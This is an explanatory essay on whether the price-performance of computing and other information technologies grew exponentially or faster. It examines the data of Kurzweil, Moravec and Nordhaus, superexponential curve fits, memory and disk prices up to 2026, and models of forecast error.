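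Besides a rising line, however, the law needs a growth rate for the early decades that can be compared with the later ones, and few machines determine that rate. Kurzweil's list has seven from 1900 to 1940, beginning with Babbage's engine. A least-squares line through all seven gives a doubling time of about 4.0 years and a gain of some 950-fold over the 40 years. Without Babbage's engine, which was never built, the doubling time is 4.6 years and the gain is about 420-fold, less than half as large.

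Even so, a 420-fold gain would be remarkable for adding machines, and Kurzweil could fairly say that his argument still holds. Tuomi's objections show that someone should check the early data, but deleting one or two points leaves the others unchecked.

### Nordhaus's machines

Nordhaus started from Moravec's work. In the 2002 version he wrote that Moravec's data had little documentation and some errors, so he set out to verify all of it from original sources. That version covered 187 devices, and the 2007 article covers 253.

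Most of the data for 1945 to 1961 come from technical surveys by the US Army, which recorded the characteristics of early computers in detail. For later machines, Nordhaus used studies by Kenneth Knight, who measured computers at the research organisation RAND in the 1960s, and a price list that John McCallum keeps online.

No such surveys covered the years before 1940, so Nordhaus and a research assistant, Eric Weese, gathered figures for 32 early technologies from a mix of historical documents. Nordhaus judged 12 of them reasonably reliable. According to a 1909 advertising booklet from the Burroughs company, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half on a Burroughs machine. That sixfold advantage is not an extravagant claim. Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test of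 1889, but it could only count. For the abacus, Nordhaus used a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion averaged 75 seconds on an addition problem that took the US Army's best operator 120 seconds on an electric calculator. Nordhaus estimated that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone using pencil and paper, and that an ordinary licensed abacus user was only about 10% faster than pencil and paper.

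Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. He also treated simple adding machines as having one word of memory. Estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three, and he says all his pre-1945 figures are subject to large errors.

Nordhaus measured the price of computing as the cost of doing a calculation. To turn a machine's purchase price into an hourly cost, he charged 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine then costs $1,000 × 0.20 / 2,000, or ten cents an hour, before running costs. He divided the total hourly cost by the number of calculations done in an hour and adjusted for inflation.

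No single test of speed works for both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus joined several. He used addition time for the earliest devices, Moravec's and Knight's formulas for the first computers, and then standard test programs, ending with the SPEC suite, which runs demanding tasks such as compiling programs and simulating car crashes. Each join could introduce a small error, and these errors might add up over a trillionfold range. As a check, a colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on a trillion additions and a hundred billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the joined series, so the joins had introduced little cumulative error for arithmetic.

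The choice of test mattered more over short periods. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose 62% a year in Nordhaus's series, doubling every 13 months. On WorldBench, which tests ordinary office programs, it rose 52% a year and doubled every 16 months.

### The break in the 1940s

To estimate growth by decade, Nordhaus fitted a chain of straight lines on a logarithmic scale, joined end to end, to the prices of 235 machines:

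log P = a + b₀t + b₁ max(0, t − 1945) + b₂ max(0, t − 1955) + …

P is the price of computing and t is the year. Each new term is zero until its date and then adds to the slope. The slope is b₀ before 1945, b₀ + b₁ from 1945 to 1955, and so on, so each new coefficient measures how much the trend changed at that date.

His rates are slopes on the logarithmic scale, so a listed decline of 45% a year means the price falls by 36% in a year. The table gives both the slopes and the actual yearly declines, and lists the halving times beside the doubling times that Moravec and Kurzweil stated or implied for roughly the same years.

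| Period | Logarithmic decline per year | Ordinary fall per year | Halving time | Moravec's and Kurzweil's doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 116 years | 4 years (Moravec), 3 years (Kurzweil) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 36% | 18 months | 2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 35% | 20 months | 2 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 30% | 23 months | 2 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 19% | 39 months | 2 years, then 18 months (Moravec) |
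| 1985–1995 | 74% | 52% | 11 months | 18 months, then 1 year (Moravec) |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 46% | 14 months | 1 year |

The decline before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. Its standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.6% a year to a rise of about 1.4%. Only two of the later changes in slope are clearly significant, the accelerations in 1945 and 1985.

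Because Nordhaus had fixed the dates of these possible breaks in advance, he also searched for the single year that best divided the series into a slow period and a fast one. The most likely year was 1944, although the data could not confidently distinguish it from the years on either side. In 2002, using data on fewer machines, he had put the break at 1940. Both dates fall in the period when engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs.

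The slowdown after the 1960s is harder to date. In the 2007 regression, it is worst from 1975 to 1985. The 2002 version allowed breaks in 1940, 1960 and 1980 instead and found a slow period from 1960 to 1980. Nordhaus left its timing and cause open.

### Which parts of the claim survive

Kurzweil's doubling every three years means growth of about 23% a year on Nordhaus's logarithmic scale (ln 2 / 3 = 0.231), whereas Nordhaus found 0.6%. Over 40 years, price-performance would grow by a factor of about 10,000 at Kurzweil's rate and less than 1.3 at Nordhaus's. Kurzweil's rate also gives about ten times Moravec's thousandfold gain over the same 40 years, even though much of Kurzweil's data came from Moravec.

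Even large errors in the early data wouldn't explain the difference between Nordhaus's growth rate and Kurzweil's. Suppose Nordhaus had rated a 1900 machine three times too high and a 1940 machine three times too low. Correcting both would multiply the growth over that period by nine. This would add 5.5 percentage points a year, bringing the rate to about 6%, a quarter of Kurzweil's.

A difference in definition explains some of the disagreement. Moravec divided a machine's speed by its purchase price. Nordhaus also counted labour and other running costs, and rising wages kept up the cost of any calculation that needed a human operator. His figures in hours of wages remove that effect. A million calculations cost 278 hours of wages by hand and 31 on the median machine of 1900–1939, a ninefold improvement. The gain in speed alone was similar. That median machine was 18 times as fast as a clerk,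 and the best machines before the war were between 10 and 100 times as fast. Moravec's caption, by contrast, gives a thousandfold gain in the speed of calculation over manual methods.

A third estimate falls between the other two. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several cost series, including one that Muehlhauser and Rieber had extended to 2014. That series shows a gain of about 250-fold in the 48 years before the 1940s, or a doubling every six years. It descends largely from Moravec's table, so it can't be used to decide which set of early figures is right, but it suggests that a three-year doubling is too fast even for Moravec's own kind of data. Nordhaus's figures deserve more weight for these decades, because he went back to the documents and marked which of his figures he trusted.

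The forecasters' figures are much more accurate for the years after 1945. Moravec's two-year doubling for the 1950s to the 1970s is close to Nordhaus's average for 1945 to 1980, a decline in cost of 37% a year, or a halving every 22 months. For the 1990s, both forecasters give a figure of one year, which is within about two months of Nordhaus's. Progress was also faster after 1980, at 64% a year, which supports Kurzweil's move from two years to one. But progress slowed for at least a decade before it sped up sharply, and from 1975 to 1985 the cost of computing halved more slowly than Kurzweil claimed it had in the age of adding machines.

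Nordhaus's data also support Kurzweil's claim that the trend was continuous. The price of computing fell rapidly for two decades before Moore published his forecast, and it kept falling as transistors replaced tubes and chips replaced separate transistors. It fell by a factor of about seven trillion between pencil-and-paper calculation and the computers of 2006, with nearly all of the decline after 1945. A forecaster in 1965 who expected computing to keep getting cheaper whatever the components were made of would have been right.

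The price curve has a sharp corner at the most important change, the move from mechanical to electronic machines. This is evidence that a new technology can change the growth rate abruptly, but only weak evidence that the rate rises by itself over a century. A smooth curve drawn through the corner will bend upward and keep bending after the last data point, whether or not the growth rate is still rising. The argument over curve shapes, which *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* also addresses, therefore depends partly on whether the early machines belong in the fit.

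The long cost series share some of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. AI Impacts reviewed four efforts and found that two of them, an early version of Nordhaus's study and the Muehlhauser and Rieber series, built on Moravec's data. A third, by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used McCallum's price list, which Nordhaus also used for later machines. With that one list, Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, doubling every 20 months, while FLOP/s per dollar, a measure of scientific arithmetic, grew tenfold every 7.7 years, doubling every 28 months. The doubling time was therefore more than a third longer when speed was measured in FLOP/s.

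### The cost of computing since 2006

For decades, until around 2004, smaller transistors also used less power, so chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip without making it run hotter. When that stopped, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. A chip with many cores completes many separate jobs quickly but may be no faster at a single job.

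In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They linked scores from three generations of the SPEC tests, using machines that appeared in more than one generation. They then matched the scores to processors' release prices, which they collected from three websites. They kept separate scores for "speed", the time to finish one task, and "rate", the number of tasks finished in a given time.

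Performance rose about a hundredfold in the 22 years after 2000, doubling every 3.3 years on average. Growth in the speed scores slowed after about 2005, while the rate scores kept their earlier pace until about 2015. A forecaster who wants to know when a computer will finish one long calculation would therefore see the trend break about ten years earlier than one who wants to know how many customers a data centre can serve.

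Price-performance kept improving quickly. In their working paper, Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computation continued its long decline and slowed only from the mid-2010s. That date is uncertain. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates the slowdown from 2010, and Hampton's (2023) summary of the working paper, *Twenty first century progress in computing*, mentions a slight slowdown around 2010. Like Nordhaus, Coyle and Hampton fitted joined straight lines in the working paper. They allowed the lines to bend only in 2005 and 2015, so the fit could not show a break in 2010.

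AI Impacts reports a much sharper slowdown. It found that between about 2011 and 2017, the price of computing on the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or by half every three to five years. AI Impacts used the hardware's theoretical peak speed and scores from a popular processor test, while Coyle and Hampton used demanding real programs and a sample that leans towards business servers. Neither result is quite comparable with Nordhaus's, because he priced whole computers. In late 2005, for example, a $218 processor went into an $809 Dell computer, and the price of the rest of the machine was falling more slowly than the processor's.

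These differences are large enough to make a forecast badly wrong. If price-performance had kept doubling every year from 2005, as Kurzweil's latest rate implied, it would have risen about 130,000-fold by 2022. Doubling every three years, the faster end of AI Impacts' range, would have raised it about 50-fold.

Coyle and Hampton thought progress might speed up again as companies made more use of cloud computing and new AI models. Neither their series nor the AI Impacts series covers 2023 to 2026, when much of the industry's spending moved to specialised AI processors. Anyone extending the chart through those years would have to decide how to compare a machine built for one kind of arithmetic with one that can run any program, as Moravec had to with his calculators.

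## Whether computing grew exponentially or faster

On a logarithmic chart, Moravec's and Kurzweil's series bend upward, as they would if computing had grown faster than exponentially. But a few badly measured early machines or a single abrupt change can also produce a bend. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales of the Santa Fe Institute tested the bend statistically in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They rejected exponential growth in all six series they examined but could not establish which faster curve should replace it. The candidate curves lead to very different forecasts.

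### Six series of records

Heebyung Koh and the MIT engineer Christopher Magee published the data in 2006. They wanted measures that would still apply when one technology replaced another, so they measured how well a device stores, moves or processes information. Each function has one series for performance and one for performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

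| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transport | Kilobits per second | The same per dollar, allowing for distance | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

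All six are record series, which suit patchy historical data because a historian may be able to find the best calculator on sale in 1890, even though nobody can reconstruct the full range. Keeping only records also stops variants of one design from flattening the line, as they did in Tuomi's chart.

However, a record series can't show a decline, and it shows stagnation only as a gap between points. It is also sensitive to missing records. Suppose the surviving documents describe calculators with speeds of 1 in 1900, 3 in 1910, 2 in 1920, 2.5 in 1930 and 8 in 1940. Only the machines of 1900, 1910 and 1940 are records, and speed doubles every 6 years before 1910 and every 21 years after it. If the documents on the 1910 machine had been lost, the machines of 1920 and 1930 would count as records, and speed would appear to double every 23 years until 1930 and every 6 years after that. Losing that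 one machine would turn a slowdown into an acceleration, and records are most likely to be missing from the early decades.

Measurement errors don't cancel out either, because a figure that is too high stays in the series and can exclude genuine records that follow it, while a figure that is too low usually drops out. Koh and Magee's table had incorrect data for an AlphaServer, a large computer from 2001. Magee confirmed the error in 2009, and Nagy's team excluded the computer.

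### One number for the shape of the curve

Koh and Magee had treated all six trends as roughly exponential and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each. Nagy's team looked at the gaps between the data points and those lines and found that the points did not follow a straight line and that the gaps were not independent of each other.

To deal with the first problem, they fitted a more flexible curve:

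y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α sets the level, β sets the pace and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). A positive λ gives slower growth than that, and a negative λ gives faster growth. The effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which follows from differentiating the formula:

growth rate = β × y^(−λ)

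When λ is zero, the growth rate stays at β as performance improves. When λ is −0.1, a tenfold improvement in performance multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.1, an increase of about 26%.

The estimate of λ therefore tests a common explanation of exponential progress. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, argued that engineers build on accumulated knowledge, so each year's improvement is proportional to the capability already reached. λ is zero if improvement is strictly proportional to capability and negative if it rises more than proportionally.

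For the second problem, the team let errors at nearby dates resemble each other. The covariance between the errors at times t and t′ was

σ² × e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

where σ² is the variance of the errors and ρ measures how long a deviation lasts. If ρ is ten years, errors five years apart have a correlation of 0.61 and errors thirty years apart have a correlation of 0.05. Without this allowance, several machines from one unusually good decade would count as separate pieces of evidence for a bend.

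In all six series, the estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant. This is strong evidence against a constant doubling time, but weaker than six independent results would be, because the two series for each function cover the same technologies and so provide only three separate histories. The result also depends on the assumption that deviations fade. Farmer and Lafond later found that technology costs are easier to forecast with a model in which shocks accumulate. When shocks accumulate, a series can drift away from a straight line for a long time by chance. The 2011 model can partly reproduce this drift, since deviations fade very slowly when ρ is large.

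### The date at which the curve becomes infinite

If λ is negative, the fitted curve reaches infinity at a definite date. One of the curves for the invented laser scanners in the opening section behaves this way. Its first doubling takes 2.2 years, starting in 2010, and each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. Ten doublings take 17.7 years, fifty take 40.6 years and a hundred take 43.7 years. The total can never exceed

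2.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 44 years,

so the curve packs infinitely many doublings into the years before 2054. It is the power function with λ = −0.074.

In general, the doubling time implied by the current growth rate is

ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) / β.

When λ is negative, this falls along a straight line, by 0.693 × |λ| years each year. It reaches zero, and performance becomes infinite, at

t = −(α + 1/λ) / β.

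Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The number of years until that date is the current doubling time divided by the amount it falls each year. If the doubling time is two years, a yearly fall of 0.05 years puts the date 40 years away, while a yearly fall of 0.02 years puts it 100 years away. A small error in the estimated yearly fall therefore moves the date by decades, and the team judged the uncertainties much too large for any of their dates to be meaningful.

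The appendix to the 2011 paper offers a theoretical explanation for the curve. An innovation needs many separate steps and is finished only when the slowest one is. Under some further assumptions about cost, the distribution of finishing times determines the curve. If there is a latest possible finishing time, λ is negative and the curve becomes infinite at that time. Other distributions give exponential or slower growth, so the theory gives no independent reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth.

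Nobody in this debate thinks that performance will become infinite. Kurzweil found that some of his equations for knowledge and computing had solutions that reach infinity at a finite date. He rejected them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite resources, and chose a curve that never reaches infinity. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, replied that he had misread such a date, which they take as a sign that some other pattern must replace the trend by then.

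Their example is human population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population estimates and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and population growth had departed from the curve long before, mainly because fertility fell. A singularity date is at best the latest time by which a trend must fail, and it is little help in predicting when the failure will begin.

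The date a fitted trend predicts also depends on the period of data used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* examined when the growth of world output would reach infinity if its trend continued. Growth from about 0 to 500 CE implied a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implied about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied the late twentieth century. Output then fell well behind the trend.

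A chart's axis can also favour a particular date. A reader commenting on *1960*, an essay about the end of this acceleration, objected that its chart of economic doubling times measured years from 2020, an arbitrary date. When the reader used 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line passed close to the most recent points too.

### Four curves compared

The power function is one way to describe growth that speeds up. The team compared it with an exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, and the double exponential that Kurzweil proposed, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

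To allow for the flexibility that extra adjustable numbers give a curve, the team used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the fit, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be if the fitted curve and its error model were correct. A lower score is better. Each extra parameter adds a penalty of ln n to the score. With 20 data points, one extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than √20, or about 4.5, times as probable. Two extra parameters must make the data more than 20 times as probable.

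| Curve | ln y, apart from errors | k | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | α + βt | 4 | Constant | Rejected in all six series |
| Two joined exponentials | α + βt, with the slope changing by γ at date τ | 6 | Constant on each side of the break | Better BIC than the power function in five of six |
| Power function | (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) | 5 | Falls in a straight line to zero | Worse than two exponentials in five of six |
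| Double exponential | ζ + e^(η + θt) | 5 | Falls by a fixed percentage each year, never to zero | Worse than the power function in four of six |

(Each k includes two numbers for the size and persistence of the errors.)

The differences among the three faster curves were too small to rank them with confidence. Another criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter by a fixed amount, gave similar results. All the curves stayed close together over the historical data but diverged wildly beyond it.

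Kurzweil's doubling times show how small a difference in past rates can separate these futures. If his figures of three years, two years and one year belong to 1900, 1950 and 2000, they lie on a straight line that reaches zero in 2050, as a power function implies. A double exponential with the same doubling times in 1900 and 2000 would have one of 1.7 years in 1950 and about seven months in 2050, and computing power would never become infinite. The two curves' doubling times therefore differ by only about three months in 1950, while Moravec's and Nordhaus's doubling times for the years around 1950 differ by six months.

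The 2011 results support Kurzweil's claim that exponential growth sped up over the long run, and they extend it from calculation to storage and bandwidth. They don't support his choice of the double exponential, which ranked third, though the differences between models were small, and they give no usable date for a singularity. Two exponentials with a single break fit the same data at least as well, so the results also don't show that growth keeps accelerating.

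### What a fitted break means

Nagy's team did not take the good scores for two joined exponentials as confirmation of Nordhaus's view that the trend broke in the 1940s. They quoted a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". A forecaster who decides where one trend ends and another begins after looking at the chart can produce almost any recent growth rate.

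To avoid this, the team let the fitting procedure determine the date of the break, though they had still decided in advance that there would be exactly one. They doubted that the resulting curve would forecast well, arguing that a trend that had broken once could break again.

Searching for the date of a break also makes the break look more significant than it is, unless the test allows for the search, because the best of many dates will fit better than one fixed beforehand. The case against the exponential also rests on the estimate of λ, which involves no search for a break.

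A fitted break also does not mean that anything happened on that date. Suppose the growth rate rose by the same amount every year from 1900 to 2000. The pair of joined straight lines that best fits the data on a logarithmic chart would meet in 1950, even though 1950 was no different from any other year. For this reason, Nagy's team did not interpret their breaks as technological revolutions.

Nordhaus had more than the fit to support his interpretation, since his break coincides with the arrival of electronic machines. The change he found is also too abrupt for a gently bending curve. For calculation, a real break in the 1940s seems more likely than smooth acceleration throughout the century. His evidence doesn't cover storage or bandwidth, where the question remains open.

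### Later tests

Nagy's team acknowledged that they had fitted their curves to all the data, and that such fits are an unreliable guide to forecasts. Three of the four also worked on *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), a larger study that compared six models on the costs of 62 technologies. It used hindcasts, which predict known data from earlier data. An exponential fall in cost over time forecast almost as well as the best model, which ties cost to the total number of units produced. A model that combined time and total production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it, which shows that adding adjustable parameters can make forecasts worse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also judges curves for AI progress on data left out of the fit.

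The 2013 study did not include a power function or a double exponential, so it doesn't overturn the 2011 result. Its series covered only 10 to 39 years. If the doubling time falls from three years to one over a century, it may fall only from 2.0 years to 1.6 between 1950 and 1970. Noise can easily hide a change of that size, so a straight line on a log scale may forecast well for twenty years even when the long-run trend curves upward.

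Farmer and Lafond draw a similar distinction. They use an exponential for their forecasts but say, citing Nordhaus and the 2011 paper, that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Later writers have sometimes dropped that limit. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), for example, credit Farmer and Lafond with showing rigorously that long-term trends are random walks around an exponential. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to settle what happens over a century.

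Magee continued to prefer the exponential. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found that it fitted well in all 28 areas of technology they studied. But a good exponential fit doesn't show that a faster-than-exponential curve would fit worse. Nagy's team had compared the two.

None of the four curves in the 2011 test levels off. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes S-curves as compatible with technological progress, even for Moore's law. Magee had argued against S-curves in 2008, noting that one fitted to Moore's original data gives a ceiling below 10,000, while the actual figure had since reached about a billion. There could still be a ceiling at a much higher level.

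Developments after 2005 provide a rough test of the faster curves. Doubling times should have kept shrinking under the power function and the double exponential, and stayed constant under two exponentials with an upward break. Instead, growth in price-performance slowed, sharply in AI Impacts' data and more mildly in Coyle and Hampton's. The comparison is inexact because neither group tracked Koh and Magee's record series, but for at least a decade computing costs fell more slowly than all three curves implied.

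## Whether all information technologies improve exponentially

Kurzweil claims exponential growth for much more than chips and calculators. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace", including price-performance, capacity and rate of adoption. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he narrowed the claim to basic measures of price-performance and capacity, but called their exponential paths "amazingly precise".

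Critics say he charted only the technologies that fit his claim. Successful charts, however many, can't establish a claim about every technology, because a few clear failures would refute it. The term "information technology" is also loosely defined. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote one popular book that counts almost every component of medicine as information technology and infers that it must be improving exponentially. Another book attributes the slow progress of batteries to their being chemical rather than digital devices. If technologies count as information technologies only when they improve quickly, the claim is true only by definition.

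Muehlhauser and Rieber, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, collected counterexamples from core areas of computing, which no one could dispute are information technologies. Their list is also a selection, because they offered only a few examples and left a thorough survey to others.

### Clock speed and memory

Clock speed stopped following its exponential trend in 2004. Kurzweil's book, published a year later, included a chart that extended the trend to 2016. He took the projection from the semiconductor industry's 2002 roadmap, and actual speeds fell far short of it. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Twenty years later, its Core i9-14900KS reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a doubling time of about 28 years.

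Muehlhauser and Rieber found that DRAM capacity per dollar grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then more slowly. The price of SRAM, the faster memory that processors use for cache, fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and less steeply afterwards.

Memory prices have risen since late 2025 after a long decline. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint Research's figure of $1.90 per gigabit for the average price of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. The price had once been 20 to 30 cents, and it peaked at about $1 in the previous boom, in 2018. The contract price of one common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM prices fell by about 36% a year over the long run, so this 5.5-fold rise offsets nearly four years of decline at that rate.

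The cause was demand from AI data centres. According to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), manufacturers moved their best production lines to memory for servers and AI processors, which left less for everything else. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects smaller price rises in each quarter of 2027. Compounded, these would still raise prices by 8% to 31% over the year.

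### Hard disks

The price of disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-drive factories in October 2011. Prices rose and were then fairly flat up to the time Muehlhauser and Rieber were writing. They concluded that the floods had slowed the trend, at least for the time being.

Later data allow a check. *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* gives average prices for the 265,332 drives that Backblaze, an online backup company, had bought since 2009. An earlier Backblaze post covers the decades before the floods, and Notebookcheck gives recent prices for a 30-terabyte drive. None of these prices is adjusted for inflation.

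| Date | Price per gigabyte | What the price refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Over $1 million | Disks on the market |
| 2009 | $0.114 | Backblaze's purchases |
| 2011, before the floods | Just over $0.04 | Backblaze's purchases |
| 2017 | $0.033 | Backblaze's purchases |
| November 2022 | $0.0144 | Backblaze's purchases |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $0.017 | One 30-terabyte drive |
| August 2026 | $0.041 | The same size of drive |

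The price of a gigabyte halved about every 15 months from 1981 to 2011, but only every 4.6 years from 2009 to 2022. (Backblaze gives the second rate as about 0.5% a month because it divided the total percentage fall by the number of months. The compound rate is 1.2%.) Backblaze says the floods affected the market into 2013, after which it returned to normal, yet the price still took about four years to halve between 2017 and 2022. The floods therefore explain the jump in prices but not the slow decline over the following decade. If the earlier pace had continued from 2011, a gigabyte in late 2022 would have cost less than a hundredth of what Backblaze paid.

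In 2022 Backblaze itself forecast that a gigabyte would cost one cent by mid-2025, as a stable shop price rather than a sale price. The trend in its purchase prices since 2009, extended from November 2022, reaches one cent in the spring of 2025, so the forecast was close to a plain extrapolation. Tom's Hardware reported a 26-terabyte drive at $249.99, just under a cent per gigabyte, but that was a sale price in late November 2025. By early 2026, according to the same site, drive prices had risen 46% on average since September. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives and solid-state drives have both doubled in price because data centres need so much storage. By August 2026 a gigabyte on the 30-terabyte drive cost about as much as Backblaze had paid just before the floods, fifteen years earlier.

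### Changing the measure

Kurzweil knew that clock speed had stopped growing exponentially, and he usually emphasises price-performance, such as calculations per second per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber think this is perfectly reasonable, because most people care about what their money lets them do, not how a processor works. They could not find the sources for Kurzweil's own chart of calculations per dollar, which runs to 2010. Using other data, they found that instructions per second per dollar were still growing exponentially.

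The reply addresses clock speed but not DRAM per dollar or disk space per dollar, which are measures of price-performance. To exclude them, Kurzweil would have to narrow his claim from information technology in general to calculation.

Calculation has done better. Epoch AI estimates the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. A fitted exponential gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still showed that rate in November 2026. Growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of two years. The fitted line is steeper because performance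 per dollar dipped after the first quarter. A longer comparison supports the shorter doubling time, since Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

Epoch AI averages performance per dollar across chips, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Kurzweil counts only the best value at each date, which here would be Google's TPU v6e, at more than two and a half times that average. The comparison overstates Google's advantage because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia.

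The series also ends in December 2025 and includes only the price of the processor card or module, not the server around it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Computation per dollar for a whole data centre has therefore probably grown more slowly in 2026 than expected from the chip figures, and it may have fallen.

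A forecaster who wanted a faster trend could switch measures again. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year, so it halves every four or five months. This price is a sensible measure, as calculations per dollar was when clock speeds stalled. But a forecaster who can choose the measure after seeing which ones are still improving can hardly be wrong, because some measure of computing will nearly always be improving fast.

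The claim can be proved wrong if the forecaster chooses the measure and the period and defines "exponential" beforehand. Kurzweil chose the measures in 2005, when he named price-performance and capacity. If "exponential" means a constant doubling time in those measures, disks and DRAM count against the claim about "every aspect". If it means only that prices fall many times over in the long run, disks met the test until 2025, despite the price rise after the floods. This looser definition is of little use for predicting when anything will happen, because it allows prices to halve every 15 months or every four and a half years.

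### Testing a rule on many technologies

Trading examples for counterexamples cannot show how often trends persist. A better method is to collect many technologies, apply one forecasting rule to all of them and count the errors. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies. They used the random walk with drift from the opening section. If y is the logarithm of cost, μ the yearly drift and n a random shock with standard deviation K, then

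y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

After τ years, the logarithm has moved by μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. A forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as μ̂, the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast error is then

τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ)).

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the bracket has variance τK². An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the first term has variance τ²K²/m. One term depends only on past shocks and the other only on future ones, so the two variances also add:

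error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

For a ten-year forecast, the bracket in this formula is 30 with five years of past changes and 15 with twenty. A longer record would bring it closer to 10 but never below, because past data can't predict future shocks. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is 5.5K with five years of changes and 3.9K with twenty, and it can't go below 3.2K.

Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts from each possible year in each series, using only the five previous yearly changes to forecast every later year up to twenty ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K, which put the errors for milk and transistors on the same scale.

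The errors grew with the horizon at the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks carried over from one year to the next, so Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each shock repeat in the following year. They chose a θ of 0.63 to match the errors, and it did at nearly all horizons. The average of the values estimated from individual technologies was only 0.25, which their tests rejected, and they doubt that a single θ suits every technology.

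Forecasts improved as the record used to make them lengthened from four yearly changes to sixteen, as one would expect if rates of progress are fairly stable. Over the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though for horizons of up to eleven years the difference could have been due to chance.

Information technologies are not the only ones that improve exponentially. Nagy and colleagues found that beer and offshore gas pipelines also follow an exponential, but improve more slowly. Jessika Trancik, a member of that team, told MIT News that information technologies improve the fastest. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the costs of transistors, DRAM, disks and laser diodes halved every 1.2 to 1.9 years.

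Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The best-fit line through the 53 technologies is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement), where K is the size of the shocks. For a technology improving at 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, K is 0.40, or about ten months of normal progress. At 0.05 a year, K is 0.058, or about fourteen months. The prices of fast-improving technologies are therefore much harder to forecast, but the date when they will reach a given threshold is not much harder to predict.

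### A forecast for disks, and the memory shortage

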